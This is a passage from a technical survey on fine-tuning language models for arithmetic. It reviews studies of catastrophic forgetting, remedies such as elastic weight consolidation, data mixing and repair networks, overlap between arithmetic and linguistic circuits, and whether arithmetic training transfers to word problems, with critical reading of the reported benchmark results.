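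The zeros on MATH and MBPP in Tang and colleagues' experiment also seem to reflect a change of format more than a loss of knowledge. They later added a correction network with about 0.13% as many parameters as the fine-tuned model, which raised the MATH score from 0 to 35.8, close to the original 39.3. The network's training included examples from MATH, but a network that small could hardly have learned competition mathematics by itself, so most of the model's ability must have survived fine-tuning.

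Several checks can help to separate lost knowledge from a changed format:

- Count replies with no usable answer separately from wrong answers.
- Compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answer options, without asking it to write anything.
- Give the fine-tuned model the beginning of the original model's solution and let it continue.
- Try reverse fine-tuning, as Jain and colleagues did, to see whether the old ability returns unusually fast.

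The score before training can be distorted in the same way. Mistral-7B solved 8.7% of GSM8K before training on Xu and colleagues' problems and 68.3% afterwards. Xu and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the pretrained model's limited ability to follow instructions. If a pretrained model scores badly only because it doesn't answer in the required form, comparing its scores before and after training can fail to show damage to its knowledge.

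### An early case: DistilBERT

Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, studied forgetting in DistilBERT, a small 2019 model that fills in hidden words and does not write text. They trained it for 50 epochs on 21,838 additions and subtractions, then fine-tuned the resulting model on each of several language tasks and tested it. The scores therefore measure how well the model could still learn these tasks. A change of answer format cannot explain a low score, because the second round of training teaches the model the expected format.

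The table also includes a version trained on arithmetic with a penalty on weight changes, described below. CoLA tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A score of 1 means its judgements are perfect, and 0 means its answers are unrelated to the truth.

| Test | Original model | After arithmetic | After arithmetic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.483 | 0.000 | 0.419 |
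| MNLI (whether a sentence follows) | 0.807 | 0.355 | 0.795 |
| STS-B (similarity of meaning) | 0.874 | 0.400 | 0.863 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.880 | 0.752 | 0.857 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.896 |

Arithmetic itself improved, with the model's typical error falling from about 34 before training to about 1.6 afterwards (from 3.54 to 0.44 on a logarithmic scale).

Sharma and colleagues emphasise that the arithmetic-trained model lost all its ability on CoLA but kept much of it on MRPC. However, its MRPC score of 0.75 is barely better than the 0.74 or so that a model would get by always answering "paraphrase". The score is the average of accuracy and F1, a measure that rewards finding the paraphrases. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so always giving that answer would produce an accuracy of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.80. The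 model clearly kept its ability only on the sentiment test.

### Which weights the tasks share

To explain the contrast, Sharma and colleagues measured how sensitive each task is to each weight. They used Fisher information, which for a weight θ is

F = E[(d log f(Y; θ) / dθ)²]

Here f(Y; θ) is the probability the model gives a training example Y, and E is the average over examples. The derivative measures how fast the log probability changes when the weight changes. If the derivative is 2 for one example and −4 for another, F is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. Squaring keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling out. A weight with a high F matters to the task because changing it would quickly change the model's predictions.

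The 800 weights in each layer with the highest Fisher information for arithmetic were more sensitive, by the same measure, to CoLA (grammar) than to MRPC (paraphrase detection). Arithmetic training probably changes these weights, so if grammar depends on them too, it suffers more than paraphrase detection.

This explanation needs a control with randomly chosen weights. Tasks that are difficult for the model tend to have larger gradients throughout the network, so CoLA might also have higher Fisher information than MRPC at 800 random weights. The comparison would then not be evidence that arithmetic and grammar share weights. The selected weights also make up only about 0.01% of each layer, whereas training could change every weight in the layer.

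Fisher information also provides the remedy. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_arith(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_arith is the ordinary loss on arithmetic, θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures its importance to the model's general abilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1 and two weights with Fisher information of 10 and 0.1 both move by 0.2, the first adds 0.2 to the loss and the second adds only 0.002, so training tends to change the second more.

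DistilBERT learned arithmetic as well with this penalty as without it, and it kept most of its language ability. Sharma and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 down to 0.00000000005 and chose 0.00000001, where training first began to converge. Their results are averages of only two runs, but the gaps on CoLA, MNLI and STS-B are far larger than the variation between runs.

### Mathematical rules without visible damage

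Later studies do not always find severe forgetting. In *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models*, Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on textbook-style exercises, such as finding the roots of a quadratic equation or isolating a variable. To prevent forgetting, they mixed in data from Orca, a collection of general questions with explained answers. The fine-tuned model was better at word problems that use these rules. For example, it found the right formula for three electrical resistors in parallel 73% of the time, up from 8% before fine-tuning. The researchers report that it also maintained its performance on common benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions.

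In a second experiment, they trained Llama-2 7B Chat on synthetic exercises alone. Its scores on general knowledge benchmarks remained "relatively stable". The two experiments used different models and different rules, so comparing them cannot show how much the Orca data helped. Benchmarks like these usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, so they could miss damage like that in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where scores on written tests collapsed.

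Gorceix and colleagues found a side effect within mathematics. When they trained the model to put fractions over a common denominator, it failed the parallel resistor problems. It also failed when the training equations had the form A/B and the test used A × 1/B. Its success depended on how the equation was written, so a test that covers only one form can make the rule look learned or missing.

### Whether damage can spread between circuits

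If a model uses separate circuits for arithmetic and for language, training one should do less harm to the other. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compares the circuits for ten tasks in five pretrained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The arithmetic tasks include sums with three terms, written in digits or in words. The linguistic tasks include choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and completing "Roses, and other" with "flower". The researchers measured overlap by running each task with only another task's circuit left intact.

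The circuits for sums in digits and sums in words were similar, but arithmetic and linguistic circuits shared few edges and mostly could not do each other's tasks. Even the circuits for two similar tasks, finding the part of an expression to calculate first and finding the main word of a phrase, could not replace each other. Word problems were less distinct, falling between calculation and converting expressions into words. Training on them could therefore affect more of a model than training on bare sums.

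Arithmetic fine-tuning could still damage other abilities despite this separation. The researchers warn that a few shared edges might be very important to several tasks, so low overlap does not prove independence. One MLP can also belong to both circuits through different edges, so changing its weights could affect both. Full fine-tuning can change components outside the arithmetic circuit as well. The researchers did no fine-tuning in this study, so they did not measure any damage.

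Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared circuits after two kinds of training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. To find the attention heads that matter, they trained a mask that swaps a head's activations between a question and an altered version of it, and kept as few heads as possible.

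| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original model's circuit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 of 576 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% |

In another set of runs, reinforcement learning kept 72.5% of the original heads after two epochs and supervised fine-tuning kept 59.0%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original computation but learns the new task more slowly.

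Each circuit contains about half of all heads, so a random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit. The 52% after supervised fine-tuning is barely above chance. Either training replaced most of the circuit, or the search finds different heads each time it runs. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show which explanation is correct.

The circuits are also the ones for the science questions the models were learning to answer, so an ability such as grammar or programming could survive or suffer regardless of what happens to those circuits. Rojas Nunez and colleagues state that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting on general benchmarks, but they do not publish the scores. They also describe the training inconsistently. In their method, reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model, but their published curves show both kinds of training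 starting from a fully intact circuit.

The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of the circuit than the supervised model did, but its output probabilities differed more from the original model's. If this result holds up, the size of the change in a model's output may be a poor guide to how much of its internal computation has changed.

### Mixing in other data

Reynolds tested the simplest remedy, mixing MNLI examples into the equation training of Flan-T5-Base. Every mixture had the same number of equations, and the ratio determined how many MNLI examples were added. The last column is the increase in training steps compared with training on equations alone.

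| Training data | Equations solved (%) | MNLI (%) | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 81.0 | – |
| Equations only | 12.0 | 16.5 | – |
| 15 equations to 1 MNLI example | 11.7 | 83.8 | 7% |
| 7 to 1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 14% |
| 3 to 1 | 11.7 | 85.6 | 33% |
| 1 to 1 | 12.0 | 86.2 | 100% |

Even the mixture with the fewest MNLI examples prevented the collapse, and it barely reduced performance on the equations. It still contained about 26,000 MNLI examples per epoch, which is few only relative to the 392,702 equations. Reynolds ran each setting once, but variation between runs could hardly produce a 67-point gap.

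The experiment is much weaker evidence about general ability, because the mixed data came from the same task as the test. It shows that a model keeps an ability when its training continues to include that ability. Finding out whether the MNLI examples also protect translation or factual knowledge would require testing abilities that are not in the mixture. The equations are also a poor example of successful specialisation, because Flan-T5-Base solved only 12% of them after training. Reynolds cites 90.8% for a model about three times as large that was trained on more equations. A larger model might behave differently in both respects.

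### Smaller updates and later repair

Developers can also limit how much training changes the model. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which smaller learning rates reduced the loss of general ability. Another way is to update few parameters. Precise SFT, which trained about 1% of the parameters, barely changed LLaMA 2's general scores. But training few parameters does not always protect other abilities. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B lost its ability to do written mathematics after LoRA with rank 64, a learning rate of 0.0003 and only two passes through 4,000 examples. Smaller updates may also lower the arithmetic score because the model only partly learns the new task.

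HyperRepair is meant for models that have already lost abilities. It leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a small side network that corrects the model's final vector just before the unembedding step:

repaired vector = original vector + λ(x) · correction

Here λ(x) is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. It should be near 1 for general prompts and near 0 for prompts from the fine-tuned task, where the model should keep its new behaviour.

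Tang and colleagues first trained such a network for each of nine fine-tuned models. They then trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the correction for a new model from the differences between its activations and the original model's on 150 general prompts. Producing the correction takes less than a minute on one processor and needs no further training. They tested the method on three fine-tuned versions of each of two models. The table gives the average over the 15 general tests.

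| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original average and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score on the tasks they were tuned for. The repair recovered about three quarters of the loss caused by fine-tuning in Qwen and half of it in Llama.

Even these figures partly reflect new learning, because the side networks were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmarks. On ARC, all three repaired Qwen models scored higher than the original, at 55.7 to 70.4 compared with 51.4. These gains raise the average and hide remaining losses on other benchmarks, such as MBPP, where the original scored 63.8 and the repaired models scored 23.2 to 56.8.

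None of the study's 12 training tasks was arithmetic, and arithmetic would be harder for the gate to handle. Tang and colleagues treat MATH as a general test, so the gate learns to switch the correction on for mathematical prompts. For a model fine-tuned on sums, the gate would need to switch the correction off for "42 + 34" but on for a competition problem that contains the same sum.

The remedies suit different situations, as the next table shows.

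| Remedy | Preserved in the experiment | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | The ability in the mixture, MNLI | More training steps, and examples of whatever should survive |
| Penalty on weight changes | Most scores on five language tasks | Two extra stored numbers per weight, and a search for λ |
| Smaller updates | Most general scores in Precise SFT | The model may learn less arithmetic |
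| Later repair | Half to three quarters of the lost general score | Several repaired models to learn from, and an extra network that runs for every token |

Mixed data is the easiest method to try first when training a model on sums, because it needs no change to the training method. Elastic weight consolidation needs a sample of text to estimate which weights matter, but not examples of every ability. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would store 14 billion extra numbers, an importance score and the original value for each weight. Repair makes most sense for a finished model whose training data is no longer available.

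## What other abilities gain

Arithmetic fine-tuning can improve abilities it does not directly train. LLaMA-7B became better at tracking which object was in which box after training on arithmetic. Arithmetic training can help with another task if both tasks depend on the same components and training makes those components work better. Knockout experiments can identify shared components, but showing that the other task improves requires a training experiment.

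### Heads that sums and word problems share

Zhang and colleagues ran path patching on LLaMA2-7B with their generated sums and again with GSM8K. They corrupted the GSM8K prompts by replacing the request for a calculation with a different request. For example, one prompt originally asked how many gigabytes were free on a USB drive, and the corrupted version asked for a description of where they were.

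The two top-ten lists share six heads, whereas two random lists of ten from the 1,024 heads would share 0.1 on average. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost when the researchers disabled different groups of heads. The figures are probably percentages of the starting accuracy, since the model initially solves only 14.6% of GSM8K.

| Disabled heads | Loss on generated sums | Loss on GSM8K |
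|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest for that task | 69% | 65% |
| The six shared heads | 56% | 52% |
| The four heads found only with GSM8K | 2% | 26% |

On both tasks, disabling the six shared heads causes about four fifths as much loss as disabling all ten. The six shared heads attend mainly to numbers and operators, while the other four attend mainly to text. Head 29.5, for example, attends to the full stop.

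Some of the shared heads are also used for exponentiation, which the original search did not cover. For prompts such as "{A} ∧ {B} =", path patching found five key heads, three of which are among the ten strongest for sums. Disabling all five cut accuracy by 66% when the problem was written with a symbol and by 62% when it was written in words.

Based on these results, training on bare sums should help with word problems if it improves the six shared heads. The gain should be limited, because sums contain no sentences to train the four text heads. Accuracy on humanities questions should not improve, since the model answers them about equally well without the key heads.

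This prediction might be wrong. Training could, for example, adapt a shared head to short prompts such as "42 + 34 =" and make it worse at finding 42 in a long story. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning does not test the prediction, because they trained on word problems. A direct test would train the key heads only on bare sums, then measure accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP without further training.

### Two operations in one problem

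To solve problems that combine two operations, such as (61 − 45) × 45, a model may reuse the parts that handle each one. Wang and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1.4B with the merged circuit that they also used to guide CircuitLoRA. The table shows how many of the strongest edges each pair of circuits shares.

| Circuits compared | Of the top 100 | Of the top 500 | Of the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
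| Merged circuit and two-step circuit | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The merged circuit overlaps most with the two-step circuit at every cut-off. However, the controls don't include the most useful comparison, between the two-step circuit and each operation's circuit alone. If the multiplication and division circuit alone shared 69 of the top 100 edges with the two-step circuit, merging would have added nothing.

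The two-step circuit may describe mostly the second operation because of how the corrupted prompts differ from the originals. In both published examples, only the last number changes, as when (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88. The model processes the prompt from left to right, so its activations are identical in the two versions until it reaches that number. EAP-IG multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activations, which is zero at those earlier tokens, so it cannot detect the edges that help compute 43 − 7 there.

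Every version tested on two-step problems in the CircuitLoRA experiments was also trained on them, so the results do not show that practising single operations helps with two-step problems. The two-step training produced most of the gain. Ordinary LoRA raised accuracy from 0.9% to 59.6% even at rank 2, compared with 67.2% for CircuitLoRA guided by the two-step circuit and 65.5% when guided by the merged circuit. One could test for transfer by fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B on single operations and then giving it two-step problems without further training.

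### Arithmetic first, word problems second

The clearest evidence that arithmetic training helps with word problems comes from *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*. The researchers generated about 1.3 million problems, each with two numbers of up to seven digits, covering the four basic operations, fractions and percentages. They fine-tuned five models on these problems for two epochs, then on GSM8K, and compared them with models trained only on GSM8K.

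The researchers used a small and a large version of the GSM8K training set. The small one has 6,961 problems with their original solutions. For the large one, Mistral-7B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and they kept about 175,000 that reached the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the arithmetic stage. MultiArith is a set of simpler word problems that the models did not train on.

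| Model | GSM8K, small set | MultiArith, small set | GSM8K, large set | MultiArith, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Base | 7.7 → 10.5 | 17.2 → 25.6 | 17.5 → 21.4 | 31.1 → 42.2 |
| FlanT5-Large | 12.9 → 17.1 | 28.9 → 45.0 | 22.4 → 27.7 | 45.0 → 73.3 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 → 6.6 | 12.8 → 17.2 | 14.8 → 19.6 | 44.4 → 70.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7.9 → 7.4 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 21.4 → 25.9 | 55.0 → 72.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 → 7.1 | 23.3 → 26.7 | 19.9 → 24.3 | 52.8 → 75.0 |

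With the large set, all five models gained 4 to 5 points on GSM8K, 11 to 28 on MultiArith, and 2 to 10 on SVAMP.

In one published example, a buyer gets 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages, and the question is how many he bought in all. Without the arithmetic stage, FlanT5-Large used the correct steps but got both sums wrong, writing 6 + 38 = 42 and 38 + 42 = 74. With it, the model used the same steps and wrote 6 + 38 = 44 and 38 + 44 = 82.

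Better calculation can only help on problems that the model already plans correctly. Suppose a model plans 30 out of 100 problems correctly and makes no calculation error in 18 of those. Arithmetic fine-tuning might raise the 18 to 24, but it couldn't raise the score above 30. This limit is higher for simpler problems because the model plans more of them correctly, which probably explains why MultiArith gained more than GSM8K.

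The gains do not seem to come from memorised answers. The researchers removed every calculation that also occurs in the GSM8K test solutions, except those with single-digit numbers, and trained FlanT5-Base and GPT-2 again. The two models scored 21.2% and 19.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as before. The experiment had no control trained for the same two epochs on something other than arithmetic, so some of the gain might come from any extra training.

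With the small set, the arithmetic stage lowered the GSM8K scores of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large by about 7 and 18 problems out of 1,319. These losses may be due to chance, but GPT-2 Large also lost 1.7 points on SVAMP. The researchers suggest that training on arithmetic made the models harder to adapt to other tasks, and that 6,961 examples were too few to overcome this. Accuracy on the calculations inside GSM8K solutions levelled off after two epochs of arithmetic training, and longer training left the overall GSM8K score unchanged or lowered it.

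The researchers expect the findings to carry over to larger models but tested none. All five of their models are weak by current standards, and weak models often make calculation errors. Prakash and colleagues found that faulty reasoning caused most of the errors that the stronger Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 models made on GSM-Symbolic, so arithmetic fine-tuning would probably help those models less.

### Adding sums to general training

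Developers rarely train a model on GSM8K alone, so the same researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on their arithmetic problems combined with Tülu 3, an open collection of about 900,000 examples of conversation, mathematics, programming and other tasks. The arithmetic problems increased the number of tokens by about 10%. In another run, the researchers removed a random 10% of Tülu 3 to keep the total amount of text the same.

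The table gives accuracy in percent. ASDiv and MAWPS contain mostly simple word problems, GSM-Plus contains altered GSM8K problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Test | Tülu 3 only | Tülu 3 and arithmetic | 90% of Tülu 3 and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 24.5 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| SVAMP | 19.9 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| MAWPS | 30.3 | 43.3 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K | 15.0 | 16.3 | 12.6 |
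| GSM-Plus | 7.0 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| AQuA | 18.1 | 22.8 | 22.1 |

Arithmetic training raised the model's scores on simple problems by 8 to 13 points, and the gains held when arithmetic replaced other examples. On GSM8K, adding arithmetic raised the score by only 1.3 points, and replacing other material with it lowered the score by 2.4 points. Arithmetic can therefore supplement examples of reasoning but not replace them, as the researchers also conclude.

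Within MAWPS, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 36.7% on AddSub and from 45.3% to 64.2% on problems with a single operation. On problems that require several simultaneous equations, it fell from 6.8% to 4.8%, a difference of three problems. On AQuA, all the scores were close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and the apparent gain became a small loss when the researchers sampled eight answers and took the most common one.

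These limits arise partly because the training problems already name the operation, as in "Compute the value of 552 x 4". A model trained on them does not learn to decide from a story whether to add or multiply, or to set up an equation.

Including arithmetic in the training mixture made the model less dependent on particular numbers. The researchers took 100 GSM8K problems and created 50 versions of each with new numbers, following GSM-Symbolic. Without arithmetic in the mixture, accuracy fell from 15.3% on the original problems to 8.5% on the new versions, a relative loss of 44%. With arithmetic, it fell from 22.0% to 16.3%, a relative loss of 26%.

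### From a rule to a practical problem

Algebraic rules raise a similar question, because a model can practise a rule in textbook form and then need it in a word problem. Gorceix and colleagues built word problems in which Llama-3 8B Instruct could usually set up the equation but often failed to solve it. In one type of problem, a square pool with side x and a rectangular pool measuring 1 by x have a total area of 2, so the model has to write x² + x = 2 and find that x = 1. They then trained the model on the missing rule, without any word problems.

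Before training, the model often tried to guess a factorisation. After training on 200,000 quadratic equations and some simplification exercises, it consistently used the standard formula. The table gives percentage accuracy on three types of word problem.

| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Areas, all solutions whole numbers | 14 | 39 |
| Areas, no solutions whole numbers | 8 | 35 |
| Two resistors in parallel | 58 | 68 |
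| Four resistors in parallel | 14 | 60 |
| Five resistors in parallel | 17 | 35 |
| Prices of two fruits | 19 | 35 |
| Prices of three fruits | 0 | 13 |

The model improved on every type, mostly in the step it had practised. But the training equations closely resembled those in the tests. When Gorceix and colleagues first trained on quadratics with a wide range of coefficients, the model often miscalculated, so they narrowed the range to match the word problems. Each prompt also contained three solved examples that showed what form the equation should take. The model failed when that form differed from the one in training, so it seems to have learned to solve a particular kind of equation more than a general rule.

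All three models also improved slightly on GSM8K, from 64.1% to between 65.4% and 69.1%. Practising algebra may not be the cause, because the training data also included general questions from Orca. The resistor model had the fewest Orca examples (25,000) and gained the least, while the other two had 150,000 and 250,000. A control trained on Orca alone would show how much the algebra contributed.

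The evidence that models can combine rules is weaker. Gorceix and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B Chat on many separate rules, including expanding brackets and adding exponents. When asked to expand (a⁵ + cat) × a², where "cat" is a variable, it answered a⁷ + cat × a². A version trained only on expanding brackets left a⁵ × a² as it was. In another example, the model expanded an expression and then replaced one variable with another. These are single examples, with no success rate over a larger set.

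The model also learned to solve systems of equations one step at a time, with each result fed back in as the next problem. It got 88.5% of individual steps right. If errors were independent, it would complete a four-step solution about 61% of the time. Training repeated one kind of step, and the program that calls the model handles the order of the steps.

### Tasks outside mathematics

The GPT-2 Large models trained on Tülu 3 provide one of the few direct tests of whether arithmetic training helps outside mathematics, and on average it did not. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the average score was 19.0% without arithmetic in the mixture and 18.0% with it. Scores fell on ten of the 18 tasks, rose on seven and stayed the same on one. Even object counting, which is close to addition, fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the strictest score fell from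 35.5% to 34.2%, and the more lenient one did not change.

BBH also includes tasks on tracking objects as people swap them, which resemble the box task that LLaMA-7B did better on after arithmetic training. With three objects, where guessing gives 33%, GPT-2 Large scored 30.0% without arithmetic training and 33.2% with it. With five and seven objects, both versions scored below chance. LLaMA-7B already solved 66% of the box problems before its arithmetic training, so it had a working mechanism to improve, while GPT-2 Large apparently had none for these tasks.
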